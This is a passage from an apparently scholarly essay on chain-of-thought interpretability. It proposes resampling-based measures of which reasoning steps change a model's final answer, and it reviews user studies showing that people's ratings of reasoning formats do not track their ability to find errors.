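Researchers could settle this by measuring each dependency more reliably before they test anyone. For each earlier step, they could generate 100 continuations with the step in place and 100 in which the model writes a step with a different meaning instead. They would let every continuation run to the final answer and calculate

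effect = share with the target's meaning when the step is kept − share when it is replaced

Bogdan and colleagues already use a similar measure. It counts the target's meaning wherever it appears, so a sentence that the model only postponed would not count as a change. The problems should be ones the model solves about half the time, so that individual steps can affect whether it succeeds.

People would then answer two sets of questions. In the first set, replacing the correct option would reliably change the content that follows. In the second, deleting the correct option would change the next sentence but little else. If readers misjudge how models use text, they should score near 25% on both sets. If accidents of wording caused the low scores, readers should do well on the first set and badly on the second.

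Paraphrasing the sentence would be another check. If the model also drops the target when "let me break this down step by step" becomes "I'll take this one part at a time", it was responding to the exact words, not to the plan.

Readers may still score poorly at finding the steps that mattered, even when researchers measure the effects of those steps more accurately. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that had changed the chance of reaching the final answer. They also estimated the highest score possible given the random error in their measurements. On the main set of problems, the best model that had not been trained for the task scored about a ninth of that maximum. In one solution, the reasoning model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first sentence made no difference to its chance of reaching its final answer, while the second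 raised it from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues did not test people, but human readers would have to judge from the same two sentences.

### What ratings of reasoning text can establish

Asking people to rate reasoning text is much simpler than finding out which steps mattered. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people five questions about a passage, each with an answer and one of four kinds of reasoning. A quarter saw DeepSeek-R1's own text. Others saw either a summary of that text or an explanation based on it, both written by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. The rest saw correct steps that an algorithm had assembled from the relevant facts in the passage.

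| Rating | R1's text | Summary | Explanation | Algorithm's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.46, so they are probably averages. The differences are large and are good evidence that people find R1's text tiring and hard to follow, which is useful to a company deciding whether to show users the full text or a summary. But in three cases out of four, training smaller models on R1's text improved their accuracy more than training them on the other kinds of text.

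The ratings don't show that anyone understood how a model reached its answer. The algorithm's steps got the strongest agreement (4.86 out of 5) that the reasoning had helped people see why the model reached its conclusion, although no model had reasoned that way. For one of the faithfulness items, people rated whether the reasoning was consistent with the passage, but reasoning can be consistent with the passage and still be unrelated to what produced the output.

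Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected ratings and tested whether people could spot mistakes. The 80 participants checked a language model's solutions to four school mathematics problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. Thirty-seven participants saw the reasoning as labelled, self-contained steps with links between them, and the other 43 saw ordinary step-by-step text. The structured version received higher ratings for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and ease of use (6.09 against 5.69). Both differences were statistically significant in one-sided tests, though the usefulness difference would probably not have been significant in a two-sided test.

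People who saw the structured version judged 62% of the solutions correctly, and those who saw ordinary text judged 68% correctly, which was not a significant difference. Only 13 of the 37 people with the structured version ever recognised a wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. If the format made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 6% of the time. The ratings therefore show that people liked working with the structured steps, but not that the steps helped them check the model. The steps may even have made checking harder, and the structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones.

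Ratings and performance can also agree. Lim and colleagues showed people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some with planted errors. Plain step-by-step text was rated easiest to understand on average, and people located 95.5% of the errors in it. But at the end, 13 participants chose a format that sets out a plan first as their favourite and 11 chose the plain text, although people had found only 57.1% of the errors in the planned version. Even the rating that matched performance reflects how well people could check the text, and someone can find a wrong sum without knowing whether the model relied on it.
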